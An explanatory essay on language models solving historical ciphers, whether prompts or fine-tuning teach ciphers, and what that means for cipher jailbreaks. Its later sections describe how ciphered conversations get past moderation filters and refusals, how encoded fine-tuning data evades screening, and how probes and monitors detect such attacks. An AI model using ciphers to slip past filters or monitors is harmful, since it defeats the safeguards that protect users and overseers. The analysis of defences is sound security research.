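In the second half of 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, including the Enigma messages. The best known is an 1809 letter to Marshal Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, about the positions of French and allied troops. Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* reports that Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image and had a solution six hours later. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years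 in 6 hours* (2026) notes that the image was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 journal, so the model had to read the handwritten symbols before it could decipher them. Different specialists usually do the reading and the deciphering.

Church told the news agency AFP that he needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period (*‘Mixed feelings’*, The Straits Times, 2026). He asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. Tomokiyo told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. These results are better evidence of general ability than any single success, because the list existed beforehand and includes ciphers that are still unsolved. Tomokiyo said those may take years to solve because there is less relevant data to work from.

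*GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reports that the model solved a German radio message from November 1918. The message was encrypted with ADFGVX, a cipher that replaces each letter with two symbols and then rearranges the symbols according to a keyword. GPT-6 Astra used a keyword from a published history of German military ciphers. According to that history, the Germans adopted the keyword on December 9, about two weeks after they sent the message, which may be why nobody had solved it. The plaintext mentioned an English cruiser at Sevastopol and an allied squadron due on the 26th. GPT-6 Astra looked up a ship's log from the time and found that HMS Canterbury had arrived there on November 24 and an allied squadron had followed on the 26th.

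*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes another case, a puzzle whose key was the book it appeared in. The Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart published it in 1653 as two lines of 32 numbers each. The numbers came just after 32 numbered petitions, so Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tried using each number to pick a word from the corresponding petition and taking that word's first letter. The first line came out as "O God uphold King Charls the Second and". The model solved the puzzle without help, in 44 minutes and 176,000 tokens.

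Jaff had spent months trying to get other leading models to solve an old cipher, without a single verified success. Claude's success suggests that the models had improved, but Jaff also told Claude to avoid the hardest problems and any cipher that could have several plausible answers. He thinks other leading models might have solved this one too, and credits Claude mainly with noticing that it was easy.

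### Knowing when a solution is right

Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026), a Swiss report on the recent solutions, raises the question of how reliable they are. Models sometimes produce convincing nonsense, and Urquhart and Napoleon's staff can no longer confirm whether an answer is correct.

The decoded text often shows whether a cipher solution is correct. Church told Live Science that an incorrect key has practically no chance of producing a coherent message that also fits the history. By Shannon's figures, a random string of 64 letters reads as English with a probability of roughly 2^(−3.2 × 64), or about 2^−205, so a wrong rule for Urquhart's two lines would almost certainly give gibberish, even if Claude had tried a billion rules first. The rhyme between the two lines and Urquhart's committed royalism also support the solution.

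The test becomes weaker when a solver can make exceptions. Claude then solved a longer puzzle by Urquhart from 1652, with 285 numbers, by taking one letter from each page of another of his books. The result was a rhyming prayer for the king, but nine letters in the fifth line made no sense, and from the 159th number onward, every number referred to the page before the expected one. Claude reported both problems and suggested that Urquhart had used one page twice or that the printer had repeated a number.

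A reader of Schneier on Security (2026) later checked with the University of Glasgow, whose copy of the book has continuous page numbers at that point, so a missing or duplicated page can't explain the shift. The solution is still very likely right overall, because a single shift gives a solver little extra freedom and more than a hundred letters after it read as verse. The nine letters remain unsolved.

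Models can also run this kind of test themselves while they work, discarding a key that gives gibberish and trying another. Deciphering therefore suits a system that can make many attempts. Schneier explains Claude's success by saying that AI is "good at things that involve lots of searching and testing," a remark quoted in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026).

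### What training adds

None of these solutions required demonstrations of the cipher or a weight update for it. If nobody had published the answers, as appears to be the case, the models can't have recalled them from pretraining either. They combined the ciphertext with other information, such as a likely place name, a list of old keywords or the text of a book. Some of that information wasn't in the prompt, so the models had to remember it or look it up with tools.

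Training still mattered, because it gave the models the general skill. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and makes it more likely to use the same methods again. The company reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working, and that it improved with more training and more time to think. The methods o1 learned apply to ciphers, mathematics and programming, whereas Shen and Smith's cipher solver works only on substitution ciphers.

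It is unclear how much of the progress since CipherBank came from better training and how much from tools and time. The models tested in CipherBank had to write out the plaintext themselves, while GPT-6 Astra could run programs for two days. GPT-5.1, which failed to undo the letter ciphers in RASHID, might also have done better with tools and more time.

Once a model has found the key, it can use a program to decipher messages and encipher its replies with equal accuracy. Without a program, the model has to convert each letter in writing, which is slow and leaves written steps that a safeguard could inspect.

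## Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning can remove the need for those written steps by storing the cipher in the model's weights. It is less clear whether fine-tuning teaches a cipher better than examples in the prompt do. The most careful comparisons of the two methods used artificial grammars, made-up facts and invented mathematics, so their results apply to ciphers only by analogy.

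### What training on pairs does

A simple toy model has a 26 × 26 grid of scores as its only weights, with one score for each pair of plaintext and ciphertext letters. To encode b, it turns the 26 scores for b into probabilities with the same exponential formula that attention uses. If every score starts at zero, each ciphertext letter initially has a probability of 1/26, or about 4%.

Now train it on the pair b → q. Each step changes the scores for b like this:

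change in the score of q = η(1 − p(q))

change in the score of any other letter j = −η p(j)

Here p is the probability the model currently gives a letter, and η is the step size. With a step size of 1, the probability of q rises to 10% after one step, 22% after two and 87% after ten. The updates get smaller as the probability of q approaches 100%.

In the toy model, training on b → q doesn't affect any other letter. Real models use the same weights for many tasks, so each training step also changes how they handle other text. This lets a model pick up general habits from a few pairs, such as replying in the cipher, but it can also destroy existing skills. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After full fine-tuning on descending order, it sorted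 85% of sequences correctly in the new order and none in the old one. Forgetting is rarely this complete in a large model, and prompting avoids it because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

A model that has learned a cipher through fine-tuning can use it in every conversation without a table in the prompt. This saves little space for a letter cipher but a lot for a large codebook.

### What makes a comparison fair

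Studies that compared fine-tuning with examples in the prompt on ordinary language tasks reached opposite conclusions. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement to unequal conditions. Some studies that favored fine-tuning had used different models or different numbers of examples for the two methods. Some that favored prompts had stopped fine-tuning after one to five passes through the data.

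They argue that a fair comparison needs a precisely defined task that the model can't have learned already, the same examples for fine-tuning and prompting, the best settings for each, and a score that means the same thing for both.

The score is the hardest of these to get right. Loss, an obvious choice, measures how low a probability the model assigns to correct text. It can differ between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one for reasons unrelated to learning, because the two have different weights and different text before the test item. Loss can also fall without the model learning the right rule. As Mistral-7B received more examples, its loss fell on correct strings and on slightly wrong ones.

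Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could tell correct strings from strings with a single error. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. A cipher version of the test would check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "dad → mtm" than to "dad → mtq".

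This makes the routes comparable, but it measures recognition, which is easier than writing. A model with a score of 0.99 could still make frequent mistakes when writing a long ciphertext.

### Learning an artificial grammar

The main test language consisted of strings of digits. Its grammar had small blocks, such as "31" or "123", "65" or "645", and "87" or "987", and further rules for combining them. For example, a string could contain "658731" but never "658713". The models saw only example strings, with no instructions.

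Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, using 1 to 1,024 strings. After fine-tuning on about 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. Scores varied far more when the models learned from examples in the prompt.

| Model family | Fine-tuning, 1 to 1,024 strings | Prompt, up to 32 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
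| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns cover different numbers of strings because 32 was the most that fit in every model's context window. They can be used to compare the families within each method, but not to measure the gap between the two methods. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning did better in most models, and its lead grew as the number of strings increased. Examples in the prompt came close to fine-tuning in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

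Newer or larger models weren't always better at learning from the prompt. Llama-2-7B did better than Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral's 7B model did better than its 12B one. Repeating the same strings in the prompt made the results worse, but repetition helped fine-tuning. The Llama 3 models typically needed about 37 passes through the data to reach their best score.

In-context learning might well match fine-tuning in models with more than 13 billion weights. The researchers expect fine-tuning to remain better because they think both methods improve with size. But in their results, size helped only in-context learning, and fine-tuning was already above 0.99, with almost no room to improve. They tested only full fine-tuning, so LoRA could give different results.

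### Changed rules and unfamiliar symbols

Ghosh and colleagues also taught the models only the original grammar, then tested them on versions with one to five rules changed. Models taught by fine-tuning and models given examples in the prompt performed about equally. Both handled the smallest change but did poorly on the rest.

For a cipher, the equivalent would be to teach a model one table and test it on another. Even a skilled model couldn't work out the changed entries, so this result doesn't favor either fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. It does matter that changing the table takes a few edits to a prompt but another round of training for a fine-tuned model.

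The researchers wrote the same grammars in digits, in Latin letters and in tokens that rarely appear in pretraining data, and tested Qwen-2.5-7B on each version. Changing the symbols affected the results more than changing the grammar did, especially for learning from examples in the prompt, which performed worst with the rare tokens. Fine-tuning was more stable, probably because it can change how the model represents a token.

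Ciphertext in ordinary letters is a milder case, because a model has seen "q" and "tm" many times, just not in place of "bad". The result is more relevant to a cipher written in rare symbols, where the model would first have to learn the symbols themselves.

### Reversals and other inferences

A model can memorize its training data and still fail to draw simple conclusions from it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on made-up facts or put the facts in its prompt, then asked it questions whose answers followed from those facts.

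One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training text gave each name before its description, while the test required Gemini to supply the name from the description. With the facts in the prompt, Gemini got nearly everything right. After fine-tuning, it got almost nothing right, because it chose the names of other celebrities, which it had been trained to give as answers.

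The model also did much better on syllogisms when the premises were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it had to conclude that all troff are yomp. On a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories, the prompt's advantage was smaller. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals there, perhaps because related facts supported the same conclusions.

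Two further results make the prompt look less reliable for ciphers. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words considerably lowered the score with the facts in the prompt, and ciphertext looks like nonsense to a model. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B sometimes did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning, so the prompt's advantage also seems to depend on the model.

### An invented kind of mathematics

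The closest of these tests to a cipher used "derivatoids", an invented operation that resembles taking a derivative. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the rules of calculus with arbitrary ones. Sin became "meep", cos became "morp" and tan became "moop", which is a small substitution table. An exponential bˣ became xᵇ. To transform a product, the model had to swap its two parts, then add the product of their transformed versions. So 35ˣ · sin(x) became

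sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x)

The model had to work out the rules from examples and apply them to new expressions. Some combinations of functions appeared only in the test, so memorizing whole answers wouldn't have been enough.

With few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples steadily improved the results of fine-tuning but left those of prompting about the same. Both methods worked about as well on the unseen combinations as on the familiar ones, which suggests that the model had learned the separate rules.

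Lampinen and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Their score gave partial credit for any parts of the answer in the right order, and half of every answer repeats the two parts of the question, so a model could earn some credit without applying the invented rules. A cipher test that required every letter to be correct would be stricter.

They also trained the model to name the types of function involved before answering. This helped when it had eight training examples, but naming the types after the answer did not. The benefit therefore probably came from having the extra text available while writing the answer. If the same is true of ciphers, training on worked examples could improve accuracy but would leave the model dependent on writing out its steps.

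### How the results fit together

Ghosh and colleagues gave the model plenty of practice by fine-tuning it on hundreds of examples, and most of their test strings came from the same grammar as those examples. Most of Lampinen and colleagues' questions required the model to use information in a new way, which it did more easily when the information was in the prompt. The derivatoid results connect these two findings, since examples in the prompt worked better at first and fine-tuning improved with practice.

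The match isn't perfect. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning and examples in the prompt gave closer results with few strings, but they didn't find that the prompt generally did better. Their models were small and hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks and scores also differed.

For a letter cipher, the prompt should work better at first, because a complete table has only 26 entries and fine-tuning on a handful of pairs gives little practice. Chlon and Huang's equation implies that once the prompt contains the whole table, fine-tuning can help only by making the model better at using it. That still matters, because fluency requires using the table quickly and accurately. Most likely, a prompt gets a capable model started sooner, while enough fine-tuning makes it more fluent. Neither study tested this on a cipher.

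### Whether encoding teaches decoding

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only on encoding, with examples such as "bad → qtm". The model might not be able to turn "qtm" back into "bad", even though the examples contain everything needed for decoding, since q can only stand for b.

The toy model shows why. Training on b → q raises the score of q when the input is b. A program could search the grid for the plaintext letter that gives q its highest score, but the training doesn't teach a model to do that, because the model only practices producing ciphertext. When the pairs are in its prompt, a model can look up either side of a pair and copy the other.

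The celebrity test suggests that training a model in only one direction would often fail. Gemini tended to answer with names it had been trained to produce, so a model trained only to encode might answer a decoding question with more ciphertext.

A model that has learned only to encode may still be able to decode, since a cipher has only 26 letters to reverse and all of them are familiar. If the model can write out its reasoning, it could encode the whole alphabet and use the resulting table to decode. With rot13, learning to encode is enough because encoding and decoding are the same operation.

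The reversal problem is also easy to avoid, because anyone who has the pair "bad → qtm" can add "qtm → bad" to the training data. The problem comes from training in only one direction, and it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't teach a two-way cipher.

### The case that prompts are limited

Experiments can show that one prompt failed without showing that every prompt would fail. Petrov and colleagues looked for a limit that applies to any prompt, however well written.

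Prefix-tuning leaves the weights fixed but inserts trained vectors before the text in every layer. A simpler version, soft prompting, inserts them only at the input. A prefix can reproduce the effect of any ordinary prompt placed before the text, so any limit on what a prefix can do also applies to such a prompt.

Suppose an attention head gives 60% of its weight to one letter of a message and 40% to another. A prefix takes half of the total, which leaves 30% and 20%. The first letter still gets one and a half times as much attention as the second. In general, if the prefix takes a share α, then

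new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × v

where v is what the prefix contributes. If the prefix is a single vector, v is the same for every message and only α changes. The prefix can add information, but it can't change which parts of the message that layer compares. Fine-tuning can, because it changes how the layer calculates the scores.

Fine-tuning taught the digit-sorting transformer to sort in descending order, while a prefix of one vector scored 0% on the same task. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't make it start with the largest.

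Prefixes worked well when the model already had the necessary skills. Petrov and colleagues trained a model on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 and adding 2) without specifying which one to do. A prefix could then select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix also combined two skills, sorting digits and adding 1 to each, with 93% accuracy. But it scored only 1% on a new task, counting how often each digit appeared.

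On the counting task, a small LoRA update reached 92% in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of trained values got 0%, so the prefix's failure wasn't simply due to having too few trained values.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts can bring out and combine a model's existing skills but can't teach it new ones. They predicted, for example, that a model would fail to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translations in its prompt. GPT-5.1 wrote Bafna and colleagues' disguised languages badly, which partly supports this. But the materials in its prompt helped it read them, and their underlying grammar was familiar.

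### Why the limit doesn't rule out a letter cipher

To apply a substitution cipher, a model has to compare each letter of the message with the table in the prompt, which the prefix formula allows. It doesn't have to compare the message's letters with each other in a new way. When the prefix contains many pairs, v depends on which ones the current letter attends to. For example, q can attend to "b" and t to "a". The model needs attention heads that can do this lookup, and the evidence on induction heads suggests that pretraining provides them.

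Petrov and colleagues' own mathematics supports this. They proved that a suitable transformer could follow any table matching single input tokens to single output tokens, using one trained vector with a number for each table entry. They considered this unrealistic, because someone who has a full table of answers doesn't need a learning algorithm. With a cipher, however, the prompt contains the full table.

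Ordinary text can hold less information. With a vocabulary of 26 letters, a single letter can distinguish at most 26 of the 26! possible substitution tables, so telling them all apart takes at least 19 letters. A table written out as 26 pairs of letters is well above that minimum.

The limit matters more for ciphers that require a new method. Korrapati and colleagues' model, for example, couldn't use a 20-letter Vigenère keyword from its prompt. Larger models may already have a suitable method or be able to write one out.

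In April 2024, Petrov and colleagues revised their summary. They had written that prefixes and soft prompts were "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and "cannot" learn tasks requiring new attention patterns. They changed these phrases to "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to". The sorting and counting results still stand, but they come from small models and don't establish a general limit on large ones.

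### Proofs that prompts can do almost anything

Some later proofs point in the opposite direction. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that some fixed-size transformer can carry out any computation, given the right prompt.

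These proofs concern transformers with suitable weights, but they don't show that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. One construction is also impractical. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that it would need a prefix of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ values to memorize two short pairs.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, avoided specially chosen weights by using random ones. They proved that a one-layer transformer with no training at all can approximate a broad class of smooth functions if it gets the right soft prompt. Their prompt stores a set of example inputs and answers. For a new input x, the model's answer is close to a weighted average of the stored answers, in which example i has a weight proportional to

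exp(−(distance from x to xᵢ)² / 2h²)

The number h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If h is small, the nearest example gets nearly all the weight, so the transformer works like a lookup table.

A user can't type such a prompt, however. The researchers calculated its vectors from the model's weights, and most of them don't correspond to any word. Someone who can send only text therefore has much less control than the proof assumes.

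### Proofs that prompts run out

Other proofs show limits on what prompts can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) reports that, under certain assumptions, a one-layer transformer cannot memorize some pairs of examples with a soft prompt of any length, although fine-tuning can store them. Real language models have many layers, so this result provides little direct evidence about them.

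Meyer and colleagues proved that, for transformers of any depth, the number of input-output pairs a prompt can reliably teach grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Each transformer also has a limit beyond which a longer prompt no longer helps it learn arbitrary pairs. This limit could matter for a large codebook, but they don't calculate it for any commercial model. In Zahn and Chana's test, Claude could use any of 7,000 facts in its prompt, which suggests that a table of 26 letters is far below the limit.

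Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, found that a prompt made of ordinary text has little effect on the later parts of an answer if the prompt is much shorter than the answer. If the prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token.

A letter table stays the same length however long the message gets, so the first result implies that the table's influence must eventually fade. The second result describes a problem that could affect a codebook. But both are proofs about texts that keep growing, and neither gives a length at which a real model would fail. Claude's success with a nearly full context window suggests that the second problem can arise only in texts longer than a model accepts.

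Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best prompt for a task is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A person who knows the key doesn't need to search, because they can write the table into the prompt.

The positive and negative proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions. The positive ones let the researcher choose the model's weights or insert vectors that aren't words, while Yu and colleagues' limits apply to ordinary text and fixed weights. Neither group shows how well a current model can use a cipher taught in its prompt.

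### New keys and new kinds of cipher

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful test of when a prompt is enough. It treats pretraining as practice on a large family of tasks, and a prompt as evidence about which task the model now faces.

Their example is a model trained to predict coin flips. Each training sequence comes from a new coin, whose chance of landing heads can be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal estimate of that chance is

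(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose the model should now predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of three tails gives the right estimate, 1/5, but one more head would raise it to 2/6, or 33%. A prompt with 19 heads in 98 flips also gives 20%, and one more head raises that only to 20.8%. With a long enough prompt, the model predicts almost as well as if it had been given the coin's exact bias. This works even if no coin with exactly that bias appeared in training, because the training coins covered the whole range of biases.

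Now suppose the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. No prompt can make the ideal predictor treat those as the only two options, because it settles on a single bias as the prompt gets longer. Fine-tuning can solve this by changing how the model responds to evidence.

By this account, a new substitution table is like a new coin, so a model that has learned how substitution ciphers work shouldn't need a weight update for each key. A truly new kind of cipher might need one if the model's existing skills don't provide a way to apply it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as truly new for the largest models, because their training data covers so much. GPT-6 Astra and Claude solved ciphers whose keys had never been published, but their methods drew on well-known ideas.

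### Training on what the model works out in context

The two methods can also be combined. Lampinen and colleagues put their facts in a model's prompt and had the model rephrase them, reverse them and draw further conclusions. They then added this text to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on the expanded data did much better than one fine-tuned on the original facts alone, and in many cases better than a model with the facts in its prompt.

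For a cipher, a model given "bad → qtm" could write the reversed pair, "qtm → bad", and new pairs such as "dab → mtq". These contain no new information about the key, but training on them gives the model direct practice with mappings it would otherwise have to work out each time. The added pairs must be correct, because training would also teach the model any mistakes it made in them.

### Training a model to use its prompt

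Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Another approach is to include examples in the prompts during fine-tuning, so that the model practices learning from them. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of training examples determines whether this approach preserves the ability.

Researchers trained four open models on translation and other tasks. When the examples in each training prompt were chosen at random, the models learned the task in their weights and gradually stopped using the examples. Even an example nearly identical to the test question hardly helped them. When all the examples closely resembled the question, the models learned less in their weights and became more likely to copy an answer from an example without checking that it fit.

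A mix of three kinds of prompt worked best: some with only random examples, some with only similar ones, and some with one similar example among random ones. With this mix, the models learned to use relevant examples and ignore the rest.

In a cipher version of this training, changing the key would be especially important. If every prompt used the same table, the model could store the table in its weights and ignore the prompt. Korrapati and colleagues avoided this by using a new table each time, which makes a model good at new keys rather than at one fixed key.

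Trained prefixes also fall between the two routes, since they add learned values without changing the original weights. Their capacity normally depends on prefix length. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes a version that moves the trained part out of the attention head and into a matrix, so a larger matrix can hold more without a longer prefix. Like LoRA, this requires access to the model's internals.

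### Whether a prompt is a temporary weight change

Some researchers describe in-context learning as fine-tuning that disappears when the prompt does. A simple case shows what they mean. Dong and colleagues' simplified transformer in effect builds a matrix W from the pairs in its prompt. Training can produce the same matrix. Start with a matrix of zeros and train it to turn each plaintext letter's vector x into its ciphertext letter's vector y. With squared error and a suitable step size, one training step on all the pairs gives W. For a new letter x, both give the answer

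Wx = y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + ... + yₙ(xₙ · x)

The training step stores the matrix. The transformer gets the same answer by comparing x with each pair through attention and keeps nothing once the prompt is gone.

Hsu and Lai note that transformers with suitable weights can carry out training steps like this one, as well as several other statistical methods. That doesn't mean large language models normally learn this way. According to Lampinen and colleagues, in-context learning can approximate such training where that is the best strategy, but other studies have found that its behavior depends on the model's size and the variety of its training data.

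The two routes also behave differently in experiments. Ghosh and colleagues compared which test strings were difficult under each route. Losses under the two routes were positively correlated, but the correlation stayed below 0.8 and tended to fall as the models learned more. Gemini was also better at reversing celebrity facts when they were in its prompt than after it was trained on them, which we would not expect if a prompt worked just like a temporary round of fine-tuning.

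## What this means for attacks through the prompt

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run software that screens what users send and what the model replies. An attempt to get around these safeguards is called a jailbreak. A cipher can serve as one if the filter can't read it and the model doesn't refuse in it as it would in plain English. There is a reassuring argument that ciphers invented for the purpose pose little danger to a company that controls its own models:

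1. To misuse a model through a cipher, someone needs a model that can read and write that cipher.
2. A prompt can't teach a model a cipher that was absent from its pretraining.
3. So only people who can fine-tune a model can use a new cipher with it.
4. So a company that guards its fine-tuning service is safe from new ciphers.

The argument does not cover well-known ciphers such as rot13, which a filter can decode. The argument was reasonable in 2023, but most of it no longer holds.

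### Whether misuse takes both reading and writing

An attacker can hide a whole exchange from a filter only if the model can both read and write the cipher. If the model can read the cipher but answers only in English, the filter can still read the answer, and if it can write the cipher but not read it, the filter can read the request. Models are usually worse at writing a cipher than reading one.

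The argument is right about this, but it doesn't establish how well the model must read and write the cipher for an attack to work. A reply with a few wrong letters may still be understandable. Mistakes matter more in a long technical answer, and using a cipher can also make the content of the answer worse.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured that second effect on Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but 49% under one jailbreak that disguised its output and 32.3% under another. Since guessing would score 25%, the milder jailbreak removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the harsher one about 85%. Both jailbreaks also broke up the request, so the disguised output may not account for the whole loss. The researchers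 consider the difference between the two worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### Whether a prompt can teach a new cipher

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found that ciphers absent from pretraining did not work. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that recent models, unlike older ones, learned made-up substitution ciphers from prompts alone. It also reports that these models' safeguards weakened or failed when the conversation took place in the cipher.

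Both findings can be correct, because the models changed in between. Harmless tests show the same change. GPT-4 failed on a cipher with a stated shift of 2 in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra broke Enigma in 2026. These tests are good independent evidence that prompts can teach current models new ciphers.

But those tests contained no harmful requests, so they can't show whether safeguards weaken. Rivasseau's paper is the main recent evidence on that question. It covers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the problem is unlikely to come from one company's training methods.

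Rivasseau says that, as far as he knows, this is a new kind of attack on commercial models. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, had already raised the general possibility that encoded attacks can come through the prompt as well as through fine-tuning, though they studied only fine-tuning.

### Learning a cipher without losing the ability to refuse

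A model that understands a cipher can decode a harmful request written in it, recognize the harm, and refuse. A cipher jailbreak therefore works only if the model can use the cipher and fails to refuse harmful requests written in it.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a cipher and weaken its refusals through the same weight updates. Refusals can weaken even when no one intends it. Youstra and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which training on as few as 10 benign examples led a model to comply with 80.8% of harmful requests.

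A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps everything it learned about refusing. The attack works only if that training doesn't carry over to ciphertext. One likely reason it wouldn't is that pretraining covers almost every kind of text, while companies train models to refuse mostly with examples in ordinary language. Judging whether a request is harmful also depends on understanding it, so decoding could interfere with that judgment, as it seemed to interfere with GPT-5.1's answers to questions in disguised languages.

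A company would struggle to remove a model's ability to learn ciphers, because that ability comes from general skills such as looking things up in the prompt, following stated rules and writing programs. It could more easily train the model to refuse harmful requests written in many ciphers with many different keys. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training models to resist disguised requests better, but they leave this to future work.

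Such training might not cover every cipher. Korrapati and colleagues' Vigenère model failed on new keyword lengths, and refusals learned in one family of ciphers could be just as narrow. This may be less of a problem for a large model that already understands the message, because it has less to learn.

### Who can fine-tune the newest models

Even if only fine-tuning could teach a model a new cipher, it would matter which models people can fine-tune. Most customers cannot fine-tune the newest ones.

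OpenAI lists only versions of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, for supervised fine-tuning. The service is closed to new customers, and since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has also excluded organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last customers will lose access to training on January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all their fine-tuned versions.

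Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* say that fine-tuning became generally available for a more recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on November 20, 2026. The notes for three newer models launched that month, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, list many features but not fine-tuning.

AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model that Amazon's cloud customers can train, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, but only by invitation.

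Attackers who rely on fine-tuning are therefore mostly limited to older models, but they can use prompts to attack a company's newest release. Restricting fine-tuning adds the least protection to the most capable models, because most customers couldn't fine-tune those anyway.

### Why open weights remove the barrier

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Google's *End-to-end guide* explains how to fine-tune one such model, Gemma 4 31B, on Google's cloud service. AWS and Microsoft offer fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

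A company that hosts the training can inspect the data and test the trained model. If people train a downloaded model on their own computers, nobody else sees the data, and the developer can't take the weights back. The remaining barriers are hardware and skill, and LoRA reduces the hardware required.

But a cipher is meant to hide a conversation from the company running the model, so someone with a private copy has little reason to use one. They can also train the model to stop refusing requests written in plain English. The argument's conclusion therefore fails for models with open weights, and how much this matters depends on what those models can do.

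### Screening fine-tuning data

Companies that offer fine-tuning check for misuse before and after training. Microsoft screens the training data, stops the job if it finds too much harmful content, and tests the finished model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, including self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts, and blocks a model that fails on too many examples in any category.

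*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that encoded training data could get past the checks on a fine-tuning service. A filter that can't read the data finds nothing wrong with it. A test catches only the behavior that its questions bring out, so a model that refuses harmful requests in English but complies in a cipher will pass a test given in English.

Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark to find better defenses. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B on seven ciphers, then compared several ways of detecting harmful requests written in them. Five of the ciphers produced obvious gibberish or strings of numbers, and the other two hid the message in text that looked ordinary. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each method detected.

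| Method | Five obvious ciphers | Two hidden in ordinary-looking text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard moderation filter | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| A separate language model told to watch for ciphers | 100% | 46% and 81% |
| The fine-tuned model checking its own input | 99.7% to 99.9% | 87% and 89% |
| Probe | 97% to 100% | 99% and 100% |

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors instead of its text. If h is the vector at some point in the conversation, a typical linear probe computes

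z = w · h + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where training sets the weights w and the number b. A score of z = 0 gives a probability of 50%, and z = 3 gives about 95%. To answer a ciphered request, the model has to work out what it means, so the vectors may reveal a meaning that the text conceals.

The probe has an advantage over asking the fine-tuned model to check itself, because an attacker who controls the training data could also teach the model to give false reports. Youstra and colleagues trained one probe on several fine-tuned copies, and it still worked on ciphers they left out of its training.

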